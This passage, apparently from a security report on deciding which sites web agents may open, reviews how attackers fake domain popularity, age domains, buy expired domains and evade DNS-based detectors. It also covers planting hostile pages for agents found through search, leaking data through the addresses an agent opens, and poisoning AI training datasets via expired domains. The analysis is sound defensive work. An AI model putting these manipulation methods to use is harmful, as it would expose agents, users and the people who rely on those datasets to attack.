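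The list that SPIDES needs can still be much shorter than a general reputation list, because it mainly has to cover sites where the user has an account. Years of successful orders from a shop are better evidence of its honesty than its rank, and an attacker can't get that history by buying an old domain. A user about to open an account with an unfamiliar shop has no such history and may have little to go on besides the shop's age and popularity.

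## What it costs to fake popularity

A site's popularity rank is reliable only if its owner couldn't easily have faked it. Between 2018 and 2021, four groups of researchers tried to get domains with no real visitors onto popularity lists. All four succeeded, usually for very little money, and one got a domain into the top 3,000 of a list that is still published.

Le Pochat and colleagues attribute the ease of faking popularity to the small share of internet use that each publisher can observe. A publisher that estimates a site's audience from a small panel or one kind of signal can mistake a little fake traffic for a large audience. The publishers they tested also did little to check that the traffic came from people, or even that a listed site existed.

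### Alexa's small panel

Alexa's browser extension reported the pages its users opened. In July and August 2018, Le Pochat and colleagues sent Alexa fake reports from 1,152 invented user profiles, all created from one internet address. About 20% of the profiles produced a rank, and Alexa also ranked a domain that didn't exist. A single page view was enough to enter the top million, and 12 page views took a domain to rank 370,461 on a weekend.

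Most sites received so few visits from Alexa's panel that one more visit could move a site past hundreds of thousands of others. Rweyemamu and colleagues found that more than half of the list consisted of long runs of domains in alphabetical order. Their experiments confirmed that the domains in these runs were tied in Alexa's traffic data.

Seven fake users, making 217 page visits a day between them, kept a domain in the top 100,000, the range Alexa considered statistically meaningful. The visits came from one address and took an hour or two. A single fake user, whose visits a person could make by hand, could hold a rank of about 448,000. Adding users helped more than adding page visits, because Alexa gave more weight to the number of visitors.

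Alexa seems to have tightened its checks in summer 2018. A new domain then needed two visits to each page, and the fake users also had to visit other sites. Rweyemamu and colleagues adjusted their script and continued.

Site owners could also pay Alexa $19.99 a month for a script that counted their visitors directly. Le Pochat and colleagues installed it on a test site and forged up to 16,000 requests a day. The site spent 48 of 52 days in the top 100,000 and peaked at rank 28,798, while Alexa's dashboard showed the site's traffic as "100.0% real". Alexa apparently didn't compare the script's figures with those from its extension, which had recorded no visits to the site.

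In *Building an Open, Robust, and Stable Voting-Based Domain Top List*, Xie, Tang and colleagues later showed that a single internet address was enough for this attack. They reached rank 51,530 with 20,000 fake visitors a day, and report that about 360,000 requests can reach a rank of about 2,000.

### Umbrella's open door

Cisco's Umbrella list is based on DNS lookups rather than a panel, and anyone can send lookups to the servers behind it, even for names nobody has registered. Cisco protects the list mainly by giving weight to the number of different IP addresses that look up a name.

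Scheitle and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Xie and colleagues, measured how the number of addresses looking up a domain affects its rank. A test domain reached about rank 38,000 when 10,000 addresses each looked it up once. It reached only about rank 199,000 when 1,000 addresses made at least as many lookups in total.

The protection is weak because addresses are cheap to get. Le Pochat and colleagues calculated that an attacker could cycle through 10,000 addresses at a cloud provider for less than a dollar, though slowly. They used about a thousand to reach roughly rank 200,000. Rweyemamu and colleagues used 12,000 spare addresses at their own university, with two lookups from each, and got ranks between 72,000 and 123,000. These ranks were worse than what Scheitle and colleagues got with fewer lookups, perhaps because Cisco gives less weight to addresses on the same network.

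Xie and colleagues achieved the highest rank. In April 2021, they had each of 20,000 public DNS servers pass on five lookups per domain for two test domains. Both domains stayed in Umbrella's top 10,000 every day, and one reached rank 2,859. That took 100,000 lookups per domain, about a millionth of the more than 100 billion that Cisco said it handled daily.

Keeping these ranks requires continued lookups, since test domains dropped off within a day or two once the lookups stopped. The same amount of fake traffic also produces a higher rank at weekends, when other sites receive less traffic. One domain that Rweyemamu and colleagues tested rose from rank 379,000 during the week to 230,000 at the weekend with no change in its fake traffic.

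### Majestic's long memory

Majestic counts linking networks regardless of the quality of the linking pages, so the cheapest links count as much as any others. Le Pochat and colleagues bought links for as little as $0.25 a month from a company that places them on its own sites. Their domain entered the top million after they had spent $500 over two and a half months.

It stayed there for more than two months after they stopped paying, because Majestic counts a link for at least 120 days after finding it. An attacker could therefore build up a rank, let the links disappear and then use the domain. Someone who then checked the linking pages might find nothing suspicious.

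Le Pochat and colleagues also faked popularity without buying links. They found 1,041 pages on other people's websites that would display a link to any address included in the request, and Majestic counted those links too. Finding the pages took a lot of work, but each link can count until the website's owner fixes the page.

The only ranking the researchers failed to manipulate was Quantcast's, which is no longer available. Quantcast's dashboard showed 6,697 visitors to their test site, but the site never appeared in the ranking.

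### What the tests add up to

| List | Test | Fake traffic or spending | Best rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa (extension) | Le Pochat and colleagues | 12 page views | 370,461 |
| Alexa (extension) | Rweyemamu and colleagues | 7 users a day | about 61,000 |
| Alexa (paid script) | Le Pochat and colleagues | Up to 16,000 requests a day, $19.99 a month | 28,798 |
| Alexa (paid script) | Xie and colleagues | About 360,000 requests | about 2,000 |
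| Umbrella | Le Pochat and colleagues | About 1,000 addresses | about 200,000 |
| Umbrella | Rweyemamu and colleagues | 12,000 addresses, 2 lookups each | about 72,000 |
| Umbrella | Xie and colleagues | 20,000 addresses, 5 lookups each | 2,859 |
| Majestic | Le Pochat and colleagues | $500 of links | in the top million |

The Alexa results are now history, but Umbrella and Majestic still publish daily lists. They may have improved their defences since these tests.

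Xie and colleagues also found websites that sold list manipulation as a service. One charged $40 to get a site onto Alexa's list and $4,000 to get it into the top 10,000. A rank 100 times better cost 100 times as much, which roughly fits Zipf's law, a rule of thumb that a site's traffic is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is its rank. So a gate that admits only the top 10,000 sites is much more expensive to get past than one that admits the top million. But even $4,000 is only 40 cents per user if the attacker can try the domain on 10,000 users before anyone blocks it.

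The risk of discovery was low. Le Pochat and colleagues told all four publishers what they had done and which domains they had used. Alexa and Majestic responded with statements about the value of their rankings, Cisco closed the report without comment, and Quantcast didn't reply. None removed the test domains, even from past lists.

### The botnet at the top of Cloudflare's ranking

Researchers stopped at modest ranks in their experiments for ethical reasons. The operators of the Aisuru botnet had no such limit, and their domains reached first and third place in Cloudflare's ranking in autumn 2025.

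According to KrebsOnSecurity, infected devices looked up the botnet's control domains through Google's DNS servers until early October, then switched to Cloudflare's. On 24 October the security research group XLab received a malware sample whose control domain was already second in Cloudflare's ranking. A week later that domain overtook Google. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* attributes the domain to Kimwolf, a second botnet run by the group behind the first, which infects mainly Android TV boxes.

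Cloudflare first hid part of the domains' names and added a warning that its list included "domains with emerging malicious behavior". It then removed the domains from the web version of the list. But on 5 November a botnet domain was still at the top of the spreadsheet that anyone could download, so programs using that file would have received it.

Cloudflare had designed the ranking to prevent this kind of result. When it launched in 2022, Martinho and Zejnilovic wrote in *Goodbye, Alexa. Hello, Cloudflare Radar Domain Rankings* that traffic volume was a poor measure of popularity. Cloudflare would instead use machine learning to estimate how many people looked up each domain, and they said the company was very good at identifying automated traffic. Their account is hard to reconcile with the 2025 statement by Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, that the ranking merely measured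 the volume of lookups. Either the method had changed or the estimate of users still depended heavily on volume.

A privacy measure may have made the problem worse. Cloudflare removes users' IP addresses from the data behind the ranking, so it can't count how many different addresses look up a domain. Martinho and Zejnilovic say it estimates the number from less specific information, such as the network and approximate location of each request.

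### Promotion or side effect

It isn't clear whether the botnet's operators meant to get the rank. Prince told KrebsOnSecurity that the attacker was generating a huge number of requests, perhaps to influence the ranking but also to attack Cloudflare's DNS service.

A botnet's control domain can also become "popular" through the botnet's normal operation. Each infected device has to look up a control domain to find the server that sends it commands, and Kimwolf's devices do this through Google's or Cloudflare's public DNS. XLab estimated in December that Kimwolf had more than 1.8 million devices, while Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* puts Aisuru at about 500,000. Quad9 (2026) notes that one compromised device can generate millions of lookups, depending partly on how often it retries.

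The timing also fits this explanation. If the devices had already been making the same lookups through Google, the switch alone could have made the domains rise quickly on Cloudflare's list. But the operators may have switched in order to raise the domains' rank.

The botnet's scans for new victims also caused lookups of the domain that later topped Cloudflare's list, but they are unlikely to explain its rank. Infoblox's *Kimwolf Howls from Inside the Enterprise* (2026) describes how the operators scanned private networks through residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary people's devices. Infoblox and another security company, Synthient, both saw the scans stop from early October to early November, when the domain was rising to first place.

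Some weak evidence points to deliberate flooding. Nearly 52% of the lookups for the top botnet domains came from the United States, according to KrebsOnSecurity, but XLab found fewer than 10% of Kimwolf's devices there in December. The operators may have made American devices send extra lookups. The mix of devices may also have changed in the intervening month, or Aisuru's own devices may account for the difference. The operators seem to enjoy attention. XLab suggests that a burst of 1.7 billion attack commands in November may have been purely for show.

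The botnet's normal activity could probably have produced a very high rank even if the operators weren't seeking one. In that case the rank cost them nothing. A web agent has little reason to visit a botnet's control server, so this domain posed little danger to agents. But someone who controls a botnet can have it look up any domain, including a fake shop's. Those lookups would come from homes in many countries, which makes them harder to filter than the lookups from rented servers in the earlier tests.

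### Averaging several lists over a month

Le Pochat and colleagues designed Tranco to make manipulation more expensive. It uses the Dowdall rule, a voting method in which first place on a list earns 1 point, second place 1/2 and the site at rank *r* 1/*r*. Over 30 days, a domain's average daily score is

*S* = (1/30) Σ<sub>days</sub> Σ<sub>lists</sub> 1/*r*,

with no points on days when a list leaves it out.

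Suppose there are four lists, and an honest bakery's site ranks fifth on all of them every day. Its daily score is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. An attacker who reaches first place on one list for a day scores 1, which beats the bakery that day but averages about 0.03 over a 30-day month. To match the bakery's average, the attacker would have to stay in first place for 24 days.

Le Pochat and colleagues say that Tranco at least quadruples the effort needed to reach a given rank. To match a site that ranks at *r* on all four lists that Tranco combines, an attacker can reach *r* on all four or *r*/4 on one. By Zipf's law, a rank four times better takes about four times the traffic, so if the lists are equally hard to manipulate, either method takes roughly four times the effort of reaching *r* on one list. If they aren't, the attacker can concentrate on the list that is easiest to manipulate.

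Even quadrupled, the effort needed to fake popularity is small. On Tranco's list for 31 October 2018, a domain could enter the top million by holding rank 332,778 on one source list for 30 days. Rweyemamu and colleagues got a domain to a typical weekday rank of about 270,000 on Alexa, and a better rank at weekends, using two fake users who made a total of 42 page visits a day. Keeping that up for a month would have been enough to enter Tranco's top million. The top 100,000 was harder to enter, requiring rank 29,479 on one list for 30 days.

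Tranco's scoring is more exposed to a short burst of extreme popularity. First place on one list for a single day earns as many points as rank 150 on all five of Tranco's current lists for a full month. Tranco has included Cloudflare's ranking since August 2023, so the botnet's domains could have benefited. The size of the effect depends on how Tranco converts Cloudflare's brackets into ranks. But even a domain credited with only rank 200 on Cloudflare's list for one week would have scored about as well as a site ranked 4,300 on all five lists for the whole month.

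Alex Greenland warned about such knock-on effects in the KrebsOnSecurity article, which doesn't report whether the botnet's domains actually appeared in Tranco.

In *No Ranking List Is Perfect*, Burton and da Rocha object to blending the lists at all, because each measures something different and the average has no clear meaning. They compare it to combining several shops' bestseller lists to find the world's most-read books. They also found that Tranco contained more high-threat domains in May 2022 than Alexa, Majestic or Umbrella.

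One domain that was registered or updated that month had already reached rank 18,843 on Tranco, and Burton and da Rocha linked it to phishing. So Tranco's 30-day averaging didn't keep every short-lived threat out of the top 20,000. Its rank may not have been manipulated, because a successful phishing campaign brings in real visitors.

Some of Tranco's optional filters may be more useful than its average for deciding where agents may browse. Users can create a version that leaves out domains found on only one list, or on a list for only a few days. If a domain must appear on two lists, an attacker can't fake its popularity on just the cheaper one. Le Pochat and colleagues also offer one filter that removes sites that don't respond and another that removes sites missing from Chrome's data. The first excludes invented domains, but an attacker who wants an agent to read a page will have a working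 site anyway.

### Letting each address vote

Xie and colleagues tried to build a popularity list that is harder to game, using raw DNS records from 114DNS, a large Chinese DNS provider. The records covered about 70 million client addresses a day.

1. For each address, they rank the domains it looked up. The order depends on the number of lookups and on how many ten-minute periods of the day contained one.
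2. The address gives 1,000 points to its first choice, 999 to its second and so on.
3. They multiply the points by a weight. Addresses with heavier and more varied traffic count for more, because more people probably share them.
4. They add up the points from all the addresses.

If *k<sub>i</sub>* is a domain's position among the choices of address *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of that address, the domain's total is

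Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* (1,001 − *k<sub>i</sub>*),

counting only the first 1,000 choices. Once a domain is an address's first choice, further lookups of it from there add almost nothing. A flood of lookups from a few machines therefore has little effect.

In simulations, an attacker needed 45 addresses to enter the top million when all addresses counted equally and 495 when they were weighted. But an attacker willing to send about a million extra lookups from each address can make those addresses count for more than ordinary ones. Xie and colleagues accept this drawback because it forces attackers to use many more resources.

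They also tested the voting method on real traffic. When they used 20,000 public DNS servers to manipulate Umbrella, they sent the same lookups to 114DNS. The best rank they achieved was 2,859 on Umbrella and 29,486 on their own list. The two lists draw on different users, so the voting method may not explain the whole difference. A domain ranked 29,486 would still pass any gate that admits the top 100,000.

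Their comparison with Tranco is less convincing. They calculated that the same kind of attack on Alexa and Umbrella would reach about rank 2,000 on Tranco. But they left out Majestic and used single-day lists instead of Tranco's 30-day average, which is one of its main defences.

Voting works best against an attacker with few addresses. Kimwolf's devices sit in ordinary homes and share addresses with genuine users, so they would count as over a million separate voters. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently powerful attack may look the same as real popularity. Their list is also less suited to gating agents outside China, because roughly 80% of the client addresses were in China.

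### Chrome's data

None of these experiments tested the Chrome User Experience Report, which ranks sites by page loads in Google's browser. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) describes the report's browser data as more accurate than other lists. That accuracy doesn't show how well the report resists manipulation, since Alexa also used browser data.

Google's data should be harder to manipulate than Alexa's. Google counts only people who sync their browsing history, which requires a Google account, so faking a large audience would mean creating many accounts that look genuine to a company with long experience of detecting fake ones. Le Pochat and colleagues had recommended a similar change to Alexa, whose owner, Amazon, could have required an Amazon account for each copy of the extension. Chrome's audience is also much larger than Alexa's panel, so each fake visitor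 should have less influence.

An attacker could attract real people instead of using fake accounts, for example with advertisements or scam messages. These visitors' page loads would be genuine, and a count of page loads doesn't measure whether visitors were glad they came.

Google's rank brackets are also broad. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lists boundaries at 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million, and *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* reports half steps between them. An attacker's site that barely makes it into a bracket gets the same label as the most popular sites in it. A gate can't detect a suspicious jump from rank 300,000 to rank 150,000 from the published data, because both ranks fall in the same bracket.

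### Search placement

Agents find many of the pages they open through search, so an attacker may care more about search placement than about a popularity rank. Bought links can improve both. Le Pochat and colleagues explain that companies sell links mainly to improve their customers' search rankings, and charge more for links from reputable sites. Majestic's ranking doesn't account for the reputation of the linking site, so an attacker can get onto its list with cheap links but probably needs links from reputable sites to place well in search results.

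The cost of search placement also depends on the query. A popularity list ranks a site against the whole web, but a search engine ranks it only against other pages that might answer the query. For "cheap flights", an attacker competes with large companies that spend heavily on search. For an obscure product or a newly invented name, there may be no competition. Tenable took advantage of this in its test with the invented LLM Ninjas.

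A popularity gate would have blocked Tenable's new sites if they weren't on the list of popular domains. To get past the gate, an attacker would need both a popularity rank and a good search result, but only the search result has to relate to the victim's question. A single listed domain can host pages on thousands of obscure subjects, so the attacker pays for the rank once and can reuse it for every query.

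## What it costs to acquire age and a clean history

An attacker who wants an old domain has to register one and wait, or buy one that somebody else registered years ago, because fake traffic can't make a domain older. Waiting costs little money but requires planning. A bought domain comes with its real history.

### The price of waiting

*Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) reports that a .com registration cost about $15 a year in 2017. A rule that refuses domains less than 30 days old adds nothing to that price, because the first year's fee covers the wait. A one-year rule makes the attacker pay for a second year, so each domain costs about $30.

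Waiting for domains to age delays an attacker mainly at the start. An attacker who needs one domain a day can register one daily, and after the first year, one will reach the required age each day. At 2017 prices, this costs about $5,500 a year more than using the domains immediately.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) examined 1.52 million domains that first appeared on VirusTotal between January and May 2026 and that at least five of its scanning engines flagged. Among the domains they attributed to attackers, the median age at first appearance was 60 days. About 30% were no more than a week old, and 10% were older than 403 days. A rule against domains less than 30 days old would have blocked fewer than half of them at that point, and a one-year rule almost 90%. Both rules may block more in practice, because some domains were probably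 already in use at a younger age, before anyone submitted them to VirusTotal.

But these figures leave out the oldest domains. Mashood and Nabeel assumed that any flagged domain at least three years old was a legitimate site that an attacker had compromised. They classified 159,291 domains as compromised on this basis, but acknowledge that some could be strategically aged. If we add those domains back, about 12% of the flagged domains with a known age were at least three years old, and about 21% were older than 403 days. We can't tell from the data how many of these domains attackers had aged or bought.

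Some attackers may be ageing domains in bulk. Mashood and Nabeel list ten of the largest batches of attack domains that shared a registrar and a registration date. Three of the batches, with 5,403 domains in total, date from January and February 2025, yet none appeared on VirusTotal before January 2026. Their owners may have been letting them age, or may have used them for months without anyone reporting them.

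Letting a domain age doesn't hide that it was registered in a batch. If several domains from one batch turn out to be malicious, a gate could distrust the rest, however old they are. Almost 78% of the attack domains belonged to a batch of at least five, but this figure overstates coordination because unrelated attackers can use the same large registrar on the same day. A patient attacker can also keep domains from being linked by registering them a few at a time with different registrars.

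### Dormant domains that suddenly become busy

Liu and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks built a system that looks for aged domains by scoring each domain's activity from its DNS traffic. It treats domains below the 75th percentile as dormant and the top 5% as highly active, and flags any domain that goes from dormant to highly active within a short time. They reasoned that a legitimate new service usually gains traffic gradually.

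The system flagged about 26,000 domains a day in September 2021, or about 30,000 by the researchers' broader estimate. On average, traffic to these domains rose 11-fold on the day they became active. The researchers classed 3.8% of them as malicious, compared with 1.27% of newly registered domains.

This doesn't show that old domains in general are more dangerous than new ones. The researchers chose only old domains whose traffic had suddenly surged, which is itself suspicious, and left out those with steady traffic. They also defined "malicious" broadly, counting any domain that a single VirusTotal vendor had flagged. Despite their higher rate, these old domains also included fewer malicious ones, since 3.8% of 26,000 to 30,000 is 1,000 to 1,100 a day, while 1.27% of the 200,000 new domains that the company saw daily in 2019 is about 2,500.

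The best-known example is the SolarWinds attack, in which attackers hid a trojan in the company's software updates. They registered the trojan's control domain in 2018 and left it nearly idle for two years. When attack traffic began in March 2020, lookups rose about 165-fold. The trojan sent out information about its victims by encoding it in the names it looked up under the domain. The case shows how patient attackers can be, but not how often aged domains host hostile pages, because a web agent would have had no reason to visit this one.

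Liu and colleagues also found examples closer to ordinary browsing. One domain created in 2020 hosted a fake virus scan in September 2021. It used host names so long that a phone would show only the reassuring first part.

Surge detection can catch a large campaign on an old domain, which an age rule would let through. But it can't react until the surge begins, so the first visitors are unprotected. It is also weak against small attacks, since an attack on one company's web agents might need only a few dozen lookups. By comparison, traffic to two control domains for the Pegasus spyware rose 56-fold in July 2021, from about 15 lookups a day to roughly 840. An attacker could also generate some fake traffic while the domain ages, so that it never looks dormant.

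### How an expired domain changes hands

Buying an old domain avoids the wait. Many come onto the market because their owners stop paying for them. For generic endings such as .com, Lauinger and colleagues describe three stages after a registration expires:

1. For up to 45 days, the registrar (the company through which the owner registered the name) still controls the domain. The owner can renew it, but the registrar may also auction it. At the time of the study, GoDaddy began its auctions on the 26th day.
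2. If nobody renews or buys the domain, the registrar normally deletes it. The domain then stops working for 30 days, during which the owner can still recover it for a higher fee.
3. Five days later, the registry releases the name and anyone can register it. Drop-catch services compete to register desirable names the moment this happens.

If a buyer gets the domain at the first stage, the registration continues and keeps its creation date. If the registry releases the name before the buyer gets it, the new registration has a new creation date. But passive DNS may still contain records of the name from years earlier, in which case a gate that measures age from first use would classify it as old.

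| How the attacker gets the domain | Age by registration | Age by first use | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers it and leaves it unused | Old | New | About $15 a year |
| Registers it and runs a small site | Old | Old | About $15 a year, plus hosting |
| Buys it from its owner | Old | Old | Negotiable |
| Buys it at the registrar's auction | Old | Old | Often the starting price |
| Uses a drop-catch service | New | Old | $60 to $80, or more if contested |
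| Registers it after others pass it over | New | Old | About $15 a year |

A gate can require both ages to be high, which would stop unused domains and domains that were deleted and re-registered. It would not stop an attacker who kept a small site running while the domain aged, or who bought the domain before it was deleted.

Such purchases are common. Over four weeks in 2016, four platforms listed 1.2 million expired .com domains that had not yet been deleted. About 70,600 of them, or 2,500 a day, stayed registered, and Lauinger and colleagues believe most of these were sold and only a few were renewed late. Domains sold on two of the platforms had a median age of four years. The researchers point out that these sales also bypass PREDATOR, which judges domains when they are registered, because a sale involves no new registration.

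The market for deleted domains is also large. About 10% of deleted .com domains were registered again the same day. *WHOIS Lost in Translation* (Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016) found that about 20% were registered again within 300 days of expiry, and that older domains were more likely to get a new owner.

The prices in the table date from 2017, so they are only a rough guide to current prices. Most of the contested auctions that Lauinger and colleagues followed at one drop-catch service stayed near the $59 starting price, and 3.9% of those for .com names passed $1,000. Short, memorable names can cost far more, but an attacker who only needs an old domain can avoid them. In *Panning for gold.com* (2018), Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues describe the vast majority of expiring domains as having no value.

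Most buyers of expired domains aren't attackers. When Lauinger and colleagues inspected 50 drop-caught domains six months later, 23 were parked, nine advertised online casinos and one was malicious. Users would therefore lose little if re-registered domains were distrusted, because few of them contain anything useful.

### What the new owner inherits

In *Domain-Z*, Lever, Walls and colleagues use the term "residual trust" for the reputation that passes to a domain's next owner. Other sites still link to the domain, allowlists may still include it, and software may keep contacting it automatically.

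"Domain-Z: 28 Registrations Later" compared 179 million domains that expired between 2008 and 2015 with public blocklists and records of malware traffic. It found that 27,758 of them appeared on a blocklist only after they had expired. These made up almost 9% of all the blocklisted domains but only about 0.015% of the expired ones, so abuse was rare among expired domains, though blocklists miss some abuse and many expired domains never get a new owner. Cases grew quickly, from 784 in 2009–2012 to more than 9,000 in 2014 alone. Some of the domains had a high popularity rank at the time.

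Malware contacted another, partly overlapping group of 238,279 domains only after they had expired. This is weaker evidence of abuse, and only 1.4% of these domains ever appeared on a public blocklist.

An attacker can cheaply find domains with residual trust by looking at old DNS traffic. Miramirkhani and colleagues tested this in 2019, in *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, by choosing recently deleted domains that had received at least a million recorded lookups before they expired. To avoid competing with drop-catch services, they took domains those services had missed. They registered 201 for $1,464.64, or about $7 each.

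Over four months, the domains received 650 million requests from 5.5 million internet addresses. One domain had belonged to a service that recorded the use of university computer labs, and another to a software component for Android phones. Most of the domains probably posed no serious risk, and a few accounted for much of the traffic. But the experiment shows that someone can spend $7 on a domain with a long DNS record and many genuine visitors, although its creation date will be recent.

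Lists of web addresses can also outlast the sites they point to. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examines AI training datasets in which each entry is an image's web address and a caption. If the image's domain expires, a buyer can put a different image at the same address. The paper estimates that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. On the day one dataset was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

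A rule that lets agents open only addresses in a crawler's index could have a similar weakness. An attacker who wants to leak data through which address an agent opens needs many indexed addresses, and taking over an abandoned blog's domain may provide thousands. The crawler can reduce this risk by revisiting pages often and removing dead ones. A deleted .com domain stays offline for at least 35 days, so a monthly visit should catch it. A domain sold before deletion may never be offline long enough for the crawler to notice.

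For datasets, the paper proposes storing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes. This works for images that should stay the same, provided the software checks the hash. Two of the older datasets include hashes, but almost none of the third-party download tools check them. Ordinary web pages change too often for this defence to work.

### The sale of polyfill.io

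The polyfill.io domain hosted scripts that let older browsers run modern websites. Many sites loaded these scripts directly from the domain, so its owner could run code in their visitors' browsers. In February 2024, Funnull, a Chinese content delivery company, acquired the domain and the project's GitHub account, according to SecurityWeek's *Polyfill Supply Chain Attack Hits Over 100k Websites*.

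By June the domain was serving malicious code. cside's *The Polyfill[.]io web supply chain attack* describes a script that redirected only mobile users, sent them to scam and betting sites, and tried to avoid researchers. cside, which sells protection against such attacks, says more than 490,000 websites were affected. It says the widely quoted figure of 100,000 was the maximum number of results that a search tool displayed by default.

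The project's original developer warned about the sale in February, and Cloudflare was worried enough to set up its own copy of the scripts. When people later used the project's GitHub page to report suspicious behaviour, Funnull quickly deleted their posts, according to SecurityWeek.

The registrar Namecheap then temporarily shut down the domain, according to CNCF's *Polyfill.io Infrastructure Takeover Leading to Malware Distribution*. The United States sanctioned Funnull in May 2025. cside reports that a search on 18 May 2026 still found 61,593 web pages containing the domain's name. Later that month, the domain became active again and caused login prompts to appear on the sites of well-known brands, including Toshiba and Muji, according to TJS Security Command Center's *Polyfill.io CDN Reactivation Triggers Credential-Harvesting Login Prompts on Major Brand Sites* (2026).

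A gate that checks only the page's address would miss this attack, because the user visits a legitimate site that loads a script from another domain. Checking the age of every script's domain wouldn't have helped either, since polyfill.io was about a decade old.

Re-registering a forgotten domain can have the same effect. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites a case in which attackers re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. By 2022, they were using it to steal card details from customers of more than 40 online shops that still loaded the service's script.

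### Shaping the DNS record

An attacker can also make a domain's DNS record look ordinary by choosing ordinary hosting. Notos, the reputation system from 2010, scored a domain partly by the other domains on the same machines. That evidence is less useful when attackers use the same large providers as everyone else. Mashood and Nabeel found 587,784 attack domains, about 43% of the total, on Cloudflare's network. Two internet addresses each served more than 230,000 attack domains. Many legitimate sites also use Cloudflare, so a gate that refused every domain there would block much of the web.

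Researchers have tested deliberate evasion more directly on Pleiades, a commercial system that detects infected machines. Some malware generates hundreds of domain names a day and tries them until it reaches one that its operators have registered. Machines infected with the same malware therefore fail to find many of the same names. Pleiades groups names that the same machines failed to find, then uses the wording of the names to identify the malware.

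Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, tried two ways to defeat this kind of clustering. In the first, the malware added noise to each group by looking up extra domain names that resembled harmless ones. An attacker who knew nothing about the rest of the network could make 84% of the groups too noisy to be useful.

The second was to have infected machines look up fewer names in common. To measure what this costs the attacker, the researchers calculated the density of the links between machines and names:

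*D* = |*E*| / (|*U*| × |*V*|),

where *U* is the set of infected machines, *V* is the set of names and *E* is the set of links showing which machine looked up which name. In a test with 10 machines and 618 names, *D* was 0.48 before the attack. With settings that the researchers had chosen by the usual method for such systems, the attacker could escape detection without reducing the density at all, and about 75% of randomly chosen versions of the attack worked. With more detailed settings, the attacker had to reduce *D* to 0.10, losing 79% of the links that the malware used to stay in contact with its operators.

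Retraining Pleiades on noisy examples and choosing better settings reduced the two success rates to 0.2% and 25%. But retraining usually increased false alarms, and it covered only the kinds of noise the defenders had already seen.

These results suggest that a detector can lose much of its accuracy when attackers adapt to it, and that defenders can recover some of that accuracy if they learn what the attackers are doing. But the results concern failed lookups by malware, not the hosting history of a website, so they don't show how easily an attacker could evade a system like Notos.

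An attacker who buys an established domain has less need to fake a record, because the domain's past lookups are genuine. The attacker only has to avoid an obvious break in that record when taking over.

### Checking whether the owner has changed

The natural response to bought domains is to reset a domain's age when its owner changes. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* describes a rule that blocks scripts from newly registered domains, and suggests adapting it to recognise domains that expired and were registered again.

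A gate can detect a change of ownership if a domain was deleted and re-registered, because the domain gets a new creation date. The gate only has to check whether passive DNS contains records from before that date. Other sales are harder to detect from registration records, because the public records show only the current registration and privacy services often hide the owner's name.

Lever and colleagues therefore designed Alembic, which looks for a change of owner in passive DNS. It compares the records from before and after a given date and adds up three signs of change:

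*score* = *d*(hosts) + (1 − *p*) + ½[*d*(name servers) + *d*(emails)].

Here *d* is 0 if the two periods have identical values and 1 if they share none. The value *p* comes from a statistical test and is low when the number of lookups has changed. The name servers and email addresses come from an administrative record that the domain's owner publishes. The score runs from 0 to 3.

Suppose a bakery moves its website to a new host and name server but keeps its customers and email address. Its score would be about 1.5, although the owner is the same. If a criminal bought the bakery's domain and hosting account and changed only the text of the pages, the score would stay close to 0. Lever and colleagues assumed that a new owner could rarely keep the old infrastructure. But Lauinger and colleagues note that a domain sold before deletion may stay with the same registrar or hosting company, and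 so show only minor changes.

Alembic also needs enough lookups to make a comparison. In a test on 11,564 domains, only 25.5% of 17,838 known ownership changes fell within a period it could analyse. A gate could treat missing data as a reason for caution, but this would affect many small, honest sites.

Resetting a domain's reputation can also help an honest buyer. In 2013, Facebook blocked the website for the film *Unstoppable* because a previous owner had used the domain for spam.

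The length of the reset matters too. A 30-day reset would have covered one domain in *Domain-Z*, clicky.info, which malware contacted six days after its re-registration, but it would have expired before the polyfill.io attack, which began about four months after that domain's sale.

Web archives offer another check. If a domain now offers investment advice but an archive shows that it hosted a plumber's website for ten years, that is a good reason for a gate to ask the user. So and colleagues used archives, references on other sites and incoming traffic to work out the former purpose of 128 of their 201 domains. However, an attacker can use the same archives to restore the old pages and add hostile text later.

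Certificates, which let a browser make an encrypted connection to a site, are of limited use for telling whether a domain has changed hands. Public logs record when certificate authorities issue them, so a long gap may show that a domain was abandoned. But a certificate proves only current control of the domain, so a new owner can get one. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes buying expired domains and obtaining valid certificates for them. Honest sites also replace their certificates regularly, so a new one is weak evidence of a new owner.

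Browser makers have abandoned a stricter check called key pinning, which let a site tell browsers to expect the same cryptographic key on later visits. It could have revealed some changes of owner, but So and colleagues explain that it was difficult to use and that a mistake could make a site inaccessible.

None of these checks would reliably catch an attacker who buys a working recipe site from its owner, keeps the same hosting and continues to publish recipes for six months. The domain's age, DNS record and archived pages would be genuine. The gate's operator would need to know about the sale, which the buyer and seller don't have to announce.

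## How much abuse comes through old and legitimate sites

An attacker who hacks somebody else's site, or opens a free account on a large hosting platform, doesn't need to buy an aged domain or fake its popularity. Published estimates of the share of abuse on domains that attackers don't own range from about a tenth to four fifths.

### Telling hacked sites from attackers' own

Blocklists usually don't record whether an attacker registered a domain or hacked it. In *COMAR*, Maroofi, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) built a classifier to tell the two apart. They collected 41,002 working addresses from three phishing blocklists and one malware blocklist between March and July 2019, and labelled a subset by hand. They checked each site's homepage twice, ten days apart, and counted the site as hacked if somebody had repaired a broken homepage between the two checks.

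Excluding free hosting accounts and mistaken entries, the sample contained 1,321 phishing domains and 1,008 malware domains. Attackers had hacked 42% of the phishing domains and 57% of the malware domains, and had registered the rest themselves.

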